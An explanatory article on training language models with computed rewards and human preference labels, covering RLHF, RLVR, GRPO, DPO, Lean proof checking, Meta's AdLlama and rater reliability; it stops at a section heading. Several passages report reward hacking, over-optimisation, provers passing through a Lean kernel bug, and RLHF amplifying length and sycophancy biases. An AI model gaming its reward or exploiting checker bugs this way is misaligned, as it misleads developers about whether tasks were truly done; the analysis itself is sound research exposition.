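# Training AI from Computed Rewards and from Human Preference Labels

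## How a reward trains a model, and two places to get one

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score is called the reward. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, the reward mostly comes from one of two sources. A program can compute it, for instance by matching an answer against an answer key or by running code against a set of tests. Or a second model can predict it, after learning from people who recorded which of two outputs they preferred. The rest of the training procedure is nearly the same for both sources.

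### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. A model is therefore a rule that gives every possible output some probability, and researchers call such a rule a policy. Because the tokens are drawn at random, a policy given the same question eight times will usually produce eight different outputs.

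Training uses that variation. The policy produces a batch of outputs, each output receives a reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) so that well-rewarded outputs become slightly more likely and poorly rewarded ones slightly less likely. The changed policy then produces the next batch. Nobody shows the model a correct output during this loop. Only outputs that the policy samples can receive rewards, so the method mostly amplifies behaviour that the policy already produces occasionally.

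Whether an output counts as well-rewarded depends on the prompt. Verma (2026) points out in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a reward of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the expected reward for that prompt, and the difference is called the advantage. Training raises the probability of the output's tokens when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in most early reinforcement learning on language models, gets its baseline from a value model, an extra network that learns to predict rewards. PPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value at sampling time, moving it further in the same direction does not improve the training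 objective.

### A reward from preference labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits tasks where people can recognise a good output but cannot write a formula for one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to train its InstructGPT models, and the paper's three steps are still the usual way to explain the method. The team started with GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text from the internet, and hired about 40 contractors. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. This first step, supervised fine-tuning, produces a policy whose outputs are worth comparing.

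Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the models' outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, and each pair yields one preference label for which output is better.

These labels cannot serve as rewards by themselves, because the loop keeps producing new outputs that nobody has compared. A reward model fills the gap. It is a network, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer, that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number r. Fitting that number to the labels takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

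P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of three gives 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

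Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss, which for one label is −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.31 when the preferred output scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so pairs scored in the wrong order change the parameters most.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. The reward model's zero is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. A score of 2 shows only how an output compares with others for the same prompt, not whether it is good.

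In the last step the reward model stands in for the contractors. The policy answers about 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels at all, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO updates the policy. One correction goes into the reward:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, π is the current policy's probability for that output, and π_ref is the probability under the fine-tuned model the run started from. The log term, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. With β at 0.05, an output that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.05 × 2.3, or about 0.12 points.

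*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this KL penalty. The reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the outputs have stopped getting better. Their contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

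### A reward from a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same loop but replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the output is correct. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released language models. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but uses a checking function v(x, y) instead of r(x, y). The function returns a fixed positive number for a correct output (10 in the Tulu runs) and 0 for anything else.

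Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two examples. In the first, the policy must add up the primes below 20. It can use any reasoning as long as it puts its final answer in a box. A short script extracts the answer, compares it with 77, and awards 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The script checks only the final answer, so unsound reasoning that arrives at 77 earns the same reward as sound reasoning. In the second example, the policy must write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. The checker runs the function on a few inputs with known results and gives the reward only if every test passes.

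Lambert, who worked on Tulu 3, recalls that the method was almost released under the name "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name would have suited the primes example better than the Fibonacci function, which can be written correctly in many ways and so has no single answer to match against. The coding task is usable because a program can test any version. Tulu 3's training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems with known answers and half of them instructions with constraints that a script can test.

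People still have to write the problems, answer keys and tests, but nobody has to judge the outputs, so the scale can be large. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model, R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning beforehand, rewarding it only for correct results and for following a required layout. Each of the 10,400 updates used 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million graded outputs. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

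### Scoring answers against each other

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The motive was economy. PPO's value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes up a great deal of memory, and GRPO does without it. The algorithm samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of output i, which applies to every token in it, is

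A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy answers a question eight times and is right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The values for other splits of the eight are as follows.

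| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. When all eight rewards are the same, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so code has to guard against dividing by it.) The group then provides no signal about which answer to prefer, whether the question is too easy for the policy or far too hard.

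This happens often in practice. Verma's first run had a reward of exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet attempt the task. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model partly on maths problems and had to skip about half of those problems in each batch because the sampled answers were all right or all wrong. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps a group only if it contains at least one right and one wrong answer. A checker that returns only right or wrong therefore needs questions of medium difficulty for the policy being trained, and those questions change as the policy improves.

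GRPO also works with a reward model, and the DeepSeekMath experiments used one. A reward model's scores vary continuously, so exact ties are rare. But because the formula divides by the standard deviation, eight outputs whose scores differ by hundredths of a point get advantages as large as eight whose scores differ by whole points, even if the small differences are meaningless. One later variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division to reduce bias, according to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025). With two right answers out of eight, the advantages would then be +0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.

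The KL penalty has become optional too. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which also relies on a rule-based checker, also omits it. One reason for the penalty was that a reward model becomes unreliable far from its training data. This matters less when a script compares a number with an answer key, since 77 is still the right sum even if the reasoning before it is unusual.

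### Preference labels without the loop

Many experiments on feedback use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues derived from RLHF. They started from the known result that, for any reward r, the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for r gives β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only differences in reward. Training can therefore fit the policy to the labels directly, using the reward model's loss with β · log(π/π_ref) in place of r. DPO needs no separate reward model and, in its standard form, no sampling during training, so the policy learns from a dataset fixed in advance. The pairs don't have to come from people. For maths, Lanchantin and colleagues pair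 an answer that a checker accepted with one that it rejected.

### From RLHF to both

Modern work on training from human preferences began in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons of short clips to train agents to play video games and control simulated robots. Researchers then applied the method to language models, first for narrow tasks such as summarising, and in 2022 InstructGPT extended it to the wide range of requests that users send. Researchers also trained models against checkers in those years, mainly in work on maths and code, but this was less common.

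That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that learned through large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Tulu 3 coined the name RLVR in November, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Lambert considers o1 and R1 the first successful deployments of this type of training and recalls that the rest of the industry soon made it a priority.

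Lambert writes that the reasoning models "still utilize large amounts of RLHF", and DeepSeek's recipe shows why a developer might want both kinds of reward. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing. For R1, DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety, although the 66,000 comparisons used to train the helpfulness model came from another of its language models, not from people. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking, where a model scores highly without behaving as intended. DeepSeek did not limit the rule-based rewards for maths, code and logic in this way.

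## What counts as a computable objective

In training R1, DeepSeek treated a rule as safer to optimise than a reward model. Whether it is safer depends on the rule and the work people put into it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. But "verifiable" can mean several things. A score can be easy to compute but inaccurate, or accurate without capturing what the designer wanted.

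### Three separate properties

A computed reward is a number V(x, y, z) that a fixed procedure returns for a prompt x and an output y, without needing a person to judge y. The input z is anything else the procedure uses, such as an answer key, a set of tests or a log of clicks.

That much is also true of a trained reward model. But a person can state the rule behind a computed reward before seeing any outputs, which nobody can do for the rule inside a reward model. For example, the rule for a computed reward might be that the boxed answer equals 77, that the function passes six specific tests, or that the score is clicks divided by views.

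Let S(x, y) be the score that the stated rule would give if the procedure applied it flawlessly. Let W(x, y) be the score that the designer would give after examining the output and its consequences in full. Then:

- The score can be computed if some procedure V returns it quickly and cheaply enough to grade every output that the policy samples.
- The score is correct by its own standard if V = S.
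- The score measures what the designer wants if S = W.

Suppose the rule is that the answer must equal the key in numerical value. A script that compares the two as text will reject "0.5" when the key is "1/2", so S and V differ. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, cites a stranger case in which a maths checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more.

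The script that checks the sum of primes can reward unsound reasoning even without such a bug, and whether this is an error depends on W. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about false positives, which are wrong outputs that earn a reward. If the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. A programmer can fix a faulty V, but closing the gap between S and W requires a different rule.

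### What people put into each kind

| Source of the score | Example | Human work inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A script compares a boxed answer with 77 | Writing the problem and the key; deciding which forms of an answer count as equal |
| Tests | A program runs a Fibonacci function on inputs with known results | Choosing the inputs and expected results; deciding whether to give partial credit |
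| Formal proof | A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof | Writing the definitions and the formal statement |
| Game or simulator | A chess program records a win, draw or loss | Writing the rules or the physics; choosing the quantity to score |
| Reference text | A script counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary | Writing the reference; choosing a measure of overlap |
| Measured behaviour | An advertising system divides clicks by views | Choosing the metric; the viewers' own behaviour |

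In the first five rows, people contribute once per task, before training. How much of W they capture varies widely.

An answer key can fully capture the designer's objective when the designer only wants the right number. Tests rarely capture the whole objective, because they check only a sample of a program's behaviour. A function may return the right Fibonacci numbers for the five inputs in the test suite and fail on a sixth. The designer must also choose whether to give partial credit. Lambert notes that some setups give it in proportion to the tests passed, so a function that passes nine tests out of ten earns 0.9, even if the test it fails covers the case that users care about most.

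Board games are the clearest case. The rules define winning, so a designer who wants a program that wins doesn't need to specify anything else. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi with that signal. A physical simulator doesn't define a goal, so someone has to choose a quantity to reward, such as the distance a simulated robot covers. The simulated floor also only approximates a real one.

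Similarity to a reference text can fail badly on W even when V and S agree perfectly. Suppose the reference is "The council rejected the plan" and a summary's score is the share of the reference's words that it contains. "The council approved the plan" scores four out of five, while "Councillors voted it down" scores zero, although only the second matches the reference's meaning.

### Formal proof: certainty about a statement

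Of the computed rewards, formal proof has the strongest claim to be correct by its own standard. Software checks every step of a formal proof, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean, the most prominent such system in recent AI work, is a language for writing both statements and proofs. A person or an AI model builds a proof out of tactics, which are small programs that transform whatever remains to be proved. The tactics assemble a proof term, a data structure that records the whole argument. A trusted program called the kernel then checks that the term proves the statement.

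*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that loses one point for every tactic it applies until the proof is complete. This reward is convenient because it trains the system to find short proofs, and no one has to read the proofs to compute it.

The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it because it failed to check part of a certain type of definition. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after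 receiving the bug report. By October, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean came with four additional kernels, one of which has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. If the user runs all the kernels, a false proof now passes only if every one of them wrongly accepts it.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. But a policy in training can exploit one unintentionally. At least three proofs credited to the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models passed only because an older version of Lean could report success without the usual kernel check.

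The larger gap is between the formal statement and the problem someone had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example that defines "Fermat's Last Theorem" as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts the definition. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false and cannot be correctly proved. Anthropic's AI-generated proof establishes the right statement. As Asher (2026) shows in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, that statement requires a, b and c to be greater than zero.

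### An audit of formal benchmarks

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched for such mismatches in five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Their programs scanned 13 released versions of these collections, containing 10,318 problems in total, and produced 4,833 findings.

Most of these are warnings. Lean gives every arithmetic expression a value, so 2/0 equals 0 and, in the natural numbers, 2 − 3 also equals 0. The programs flag a division or subtraction when they can't prove that the problem rules out such cases, but many flagged statements are fine. A language model rechecked the warnings for ProverBench and discarded 35% of them.

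A smaller group of 398 findings is much firmer because the programs certified the fault mechanically, for instance by finding numbers that refute the statement or by showing that its hypotheses contradict each other. Anything follows from contradictory hypotheses, so such a statement is trivial to prove. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the 398, and the checkers found 199 axioms there, which are assumptions a prover could cite as established facts. Neither total is an error rate for formal mathematics, because seven of the 13 versions are variants of miniF2F and the audit counts the same problem again each time it appears.

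The programs also can't detect a statement that is sound but requires less than the original. In one example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the original problem involved proving an inequality and determining when equality holds, but the Lean version kept only the inequality. A prover can therefore get full marks for solving half of the problem, even though the kernel checks the proof correctly.

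Such faults can push measured performance in either direction. The audit selected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, where both had solved none. Correcting the weakened statements in ProofNet lowered pass rates. Twenty selected problems are too few to show how large the distortion is across a whole benchmark, but the same faults also affect training. GRPO learns nothing from an impossible statement because every attempt scores zero, and a weakened statement rewards a proof of something easier than intended.

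### When the statement has to be right

Whether a mismatch matters depends on what the designer wants from the proofs. For AlphaProof's main training run, a language model translated about 1 million ordinary maths problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations could be unfaithful without spoiling the run, because the system tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, and solving a mistranslated problem was still practice in proving things. In the earlier notation, W was "a valid proof or disproof of this formal statement", so S and W agreed. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, however, solving a mistranslated problem would have earned no credit, so experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. AlphaProof proved three of them.

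That translation takes considerable work. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open research problems. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, yet contributors have had to correct 291 statements that did not have the intended meaning. More than a third of the collection consists of tests and supporting statements, which mainly check that definitions behave as intended. Sometimes the original text is also wrong. Attempts to formalise Paul Erdős's problem 978 showed that the question as written lacked several hypotheses. Automated provers help find these errors, since a quick proof or disproof of a supposedly hard conjecture often indicates a mistake in how it was stated.

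In frontier research, the statement alone can be too long to check casually. Xena discusses an AI-generated formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. The post also examines the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

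A designer may also want the written argument to be right, and a formal proof does not guarantee that. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the Lean proof released alongside it, and finds that the two arguments do not correspond. The Lean proof still proves the theorem, and its statement of the theorem comes from *Formal Conjectures*, so OpenAI did not tailor the statement to the proof. A policy rewarded only for the Lean proof would have no incentive to make the written proof match it.

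### Clicks as a reward: AdLlama

The rule for scoring text by clicks is easy to state, but it is hard to say whether the score is a computation or a mass of human opinions. Meta has a tool that suggests variations of the ad text that Facebook advertisers have written, and the advertisers decide which ones to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta trained AdLlama, a language model for this tool, using a method called reinforcement learning with performance feedback.

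The data came from an older feature that let advertisers test several human-written texts for the same ad. The image, title and targeting stayed fixed, so the team attributed any difference in click-through rate (clicks divided by views) to the text. The team built about 7 million pairs from texts with at least 2,000 views each and marked the text with the higher rate in each pair as preferred. A reward model then learned from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula, as it would from a labeller's choices. The team had also tried predicting the click-through rate of single texts, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts. The team then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against the reward model, with a KL penalty and a length penalty.

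The reward model picked the better-performing text in about 57% of unseen pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its errors probably come from chance in the labels. For example, if two texts have underlying click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, the weaker text will get more clicks in roughly a third of comparisons. Many texts had more than 2,000 views, so chance affects their labels less.

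Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 advertisers in the United States over ten weeks, from February to April 2024. Each advertiser was randomly assigned either AdLlama or a model with the same Llama 2 base that was trained only to imitate curated ad rewrites. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the trial gives decent evidence of an improvement but only a rough estimate of its size.

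Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, but not more ads. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so part of the gain may come from giving it more texts to choose from. The trial shows that reinforcement learning on click data beat imitation. It had no group with a model trained by RLHF on ordinary preference labels, so it did not test whether clicks are a better source of reward than paid labellers.

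Jiang and colleagues note in a footnote that click-through rate is a stand-in for the true goal, the rate at which viewers buy something or take another action the advertiser wants. These actions are so rare that measuring them would be much noisier. The trial's main outcomes were clicks, views and the numbers of ads and variations, so it doesn't establish that advertisers sold more.

The paper treats each viewer's click, or failure to click, as a small piece of human feedback, and places the method somewhere between RLHF and RLVR. It seems more useful to consider separately whether the measurement and the reward are computed. The click-through rate of an ad that has already run is a computed score, because the system counts the clicks and divides them by the number of times the ad was shown. Nobody asked the viewers which text was better.

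AdLlama's reward came from a model that predicted how appealing each text would be, based on the record of older, human-written ads. The texts AdLlama wrote during training had never run on Facebook, so they had no clicks to count. As often happens with learned rewards, after enough training steps the texts became repetitive or irrelevant even though the predicted score was still rising. The team used a second reward model and a small round of human preference labels to choose a version from before that point. Because its reward was a learned prediction, AdLlama can be seen as close to ordinary RLHF, except that its reward model learned from viewers' behaviour instead of labellers' verdicts.

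Meta could in principle have computed the reward by running every sampled ad text and measuring its click-through rate, but this would have required too many views to be practical. DeepSeek graded about 5.3 million outputs to train R1-Zero. At 2,000 views each, that many ad texts would need more than 10 billion views.

### Placing a new signal

AdLlama is confusing mainly because its data and its reward are different things. To avoid this confusion when classifying a new signal, one can take an output the policy has just produced and ask three questions about that output's score.

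1. **What produces the number?** If it comes from a stated rule or from a measurement of this very output, the reward is computed. If it comes from a model fitted to past results, the reward is learned, even if the past results were hard facts. A language model that grades against a rubric, a written list of criteria, falls in between, since people state the criteria but the model's reading of them is learned.
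2. **What would reveal that the number is wrong by its own rule?** It could be a second kernel, a larger set of tests or a repeat of the measurement. Without something of this kind, nobody can tell whether V equals S.
3. **What is the worst output that would earn full marks without any bug?** If it is easy to think of one, S is far from W. If the only way to get one is to suppose a mistake in the key or the formal statement, then the next step is to find out who checked it.

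Jiang and colleagues suggest that their method could also train customer-support models, with resolution rates as the metric. Suppose a company counts a case as resolved when the customer does not write again within a week. A new reply can't be scored until the week is over, so the company must either train on live customers and wait, or predict the outcome with a model, in which case the reward is learned. The count is easy to check because the messages are on file, but a reply so unhelpful that the customer gives up would also earn full marks.

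## How reliable human preference labels are

Unlike a count of resolved support cases, a preference label has no record to check it against. Researchers mostly test labels by asking a second person, or the same person again, and counting how often the answers match. A mismatch can have several causes, and a mistake that everyone makes produces no mismatch at all. It helps to separate four things:

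- **Random slips.** A rater misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button.
- **Disagreement between people.** Two careful raters want different things, or understand "helpful" differently.
- **Inconsistency over time.** One rater judges the same pair differently on different days.
- **Shared bias.** Most raters lean the same way for a reason the designer doesn't care about, such as length.

### What averaging can fix

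Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe slips with one number per rater, the attentiveness η, which runs from 0 to 1. If careful people would choose answer A with probability p, this rater chooses it with probability

1/2 + η · (p − 1/2)

At η = 0 the rater chooses between the two answers at random, and at η = 1 the rater judges carefully. Values in between move the probability of choosing a given answer towards one half but never past it, so a large enough panel still finds the answer that careful people prefer.

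Taking the majority vote of several raters reduces errors that vary at random from rater to rater. When raters share a bias toward the worse answer, a larger panel makes that answer look more certain. If each rater independently picks the worse answer 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of nine about 2%. But if the worse answer is longer and each rater has a 60% chance of preferring it for that reason, a majority of three prefers it 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73%.

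Averaging an inconsistent person's answers to the same question also works, provided the answers vary around a stable preference. When people really disagree with each other, averaging gives the majority's view, which may not be what the designer wanted.

### Agreement between people

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, documents its labels in unusual detail. The team trained its labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between 77% and 73% is within the margin of error, and the team had kept labellers partly because they agreed with the researchers.

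If people disagree only because they make careless mistakes, each person is right more often than the agreement rate suggests. The labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, as would two people who each independently picked the better summary 83% of the time. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the roughly 79% that independent mistakes would predict. Careless mistakes could therefore explain much of the disagreement about summaries. Researchers who discussed their comparisons agreed about 95% of the time, which supports this explanation, although discussion can also lead people to give up real differences of opinion.

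When the researchers compared summaries without discussing them, their agreement ranged from about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained policy to about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. Lambert advises collecting preference labels on outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one, so RLHF often needs labels for the harder comparisons.

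Later figures depend heavily on the task. In *TaP* (2025), Jin, Shen and colleagues had three doctoral students compare answers written in Chinese. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers ran the code from other people's comparisons and judged it again. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) covers comparisons of research ideas. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu asked 50 online participants to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used public preference dataset, and compared their choices with the existing labels.

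| Source | Design | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries; indifferent verdicts left out | Labellers with researchers 77%; researchers with each other 73% |
| Jin and colleagues | 300 pairs; ties allowed | 76.7% to 80.0% between students |
| *BigCodeArena* | 470 coding sessions; experts ran the code | Experts with each other 83.2%; with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% |
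| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Research ideas; ties allowed | 44.0% exact match; 90.0% without opposite verdicts |
| Wu | HH-RLHF pairs; new participants against old labels | 56.1% |

The 44% is less alarming than it looks because people gave opposite verdicts in only 10% of cases. In the other mismatches, one person called a tie and the other didn't. Agreement rates are comparable only when ties are counted the same way. Ties don't explain Wu's 56.1%, which is barely better than guessing. HH-RLHF's own researchers had agreed with their annotators only 63% of the time.

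Averages also hide differences between raters. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of the 227 annotators behind MultiPref, a dataset that records who gave each label, and finds that most are reliable but a minority are much less so. Giving the less reliable raters less weight raised one model's win rate on an automatic benchmark from 39.3% to 44.4%. Stiennon and colleagues had found no benefit from dropping their less reliable workers. Perhaps a poor rater's labels still contain some useful information, which a lower weight preserves.

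### The same person, asked twice

Retests are rarer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one. People first compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and only one answer in each pair used stored personal details. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better.

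The gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance, since there were only 46 strong and 29 slight ones, though it makes sense that weak preferences are less stable. The 68% figure has a margin of error of at least ten points either way. If people fail to repeat their own choices about a third of the time on a task like this, we shouldn't expect two different people to agree much more often. Some of the apparent disagreement between people is probably due to each person's own inconsistency.

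Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched existing datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers from 0 to 100, they found 683 cases of one person rating the same or nearly the same exchange twice. In 20% of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, three pairs of requests differed only in wording, and a person's ratings of the two versions were more than 15 points apart 29% of the time. One person gave 100 to one phrasing of a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

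Sometimes there may be no preference to measure. A PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for answers people give because someone asked, without holding an opinion. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, found the same habit on LMArena, where visitors vote on answers from two models. Voters could call a tie, but they named a winner 79% of the time on more than 1,000 bare greetings, compared with 72.5% across all 135,634 votes.

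Written justifications don't solve this. On some trials, Wu's participants chose an answer, then saw the rejected one presented as their choice and were asked to explain it. They didn't object in 91% of 200 such swaps, and some praised details found only in the answer they had rejected. The experiment doesn't show that their original labels were wrong, because they chose before the swap, but it suggests that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a settled view.

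### Biases that raters share

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection used to train several leading open reward models. When only one answer used lists or similar structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. Answers with more jargon were preferred 54.4% of the time. Structured answers may also be better in other ways, so the excess over 50% may not all be bias.

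Length raises the same difficulty, because longer answers often contain more information. Stiennon and colleagues' model wrote longer summaries than the human references, and after adjusting for length, the rate at which people preferred the model's summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which a slight preference for length in the labels became much stronger during RLHF. It also names sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be entangled with length. A developer who corrects for length alone may therefore push the model towards sounding more confident.

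Findings on whether people prefer sycophantic answers appear to conflict. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding that matching the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to be more flattering, people chose the flattering version only about half the time. Their rewrites were heavy-handed, with openings such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", and the raters were judging replies to opinions that a model had generated. People may react quite differently when an answer confirms their own opinion.

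In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), reviewers also rechecked HH-RLHF labels. They judged 13 of 100 random labels wrong in data used to study length bias, and 33 of 100 in data used to study sycophancy. These counts include errors of every kind and depend on the reviewers' own idea of "helpful".

Raters can also share biases that have less to do with the answers as a whole. Lambert warns that the opening words of an answer can drive the rater's choice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that strain at work could shift what a whole team of raters rewards, which agreement checks would miss because everyone shifts together. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and proposes an audit, but the size of any effect is unknown. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests responding to bias in general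 by either avoiding situations where it is extreme or modeling it and correcting for it. The second approach requires knowing what unbiased raters would have said.

### When raters can't tell what is correct

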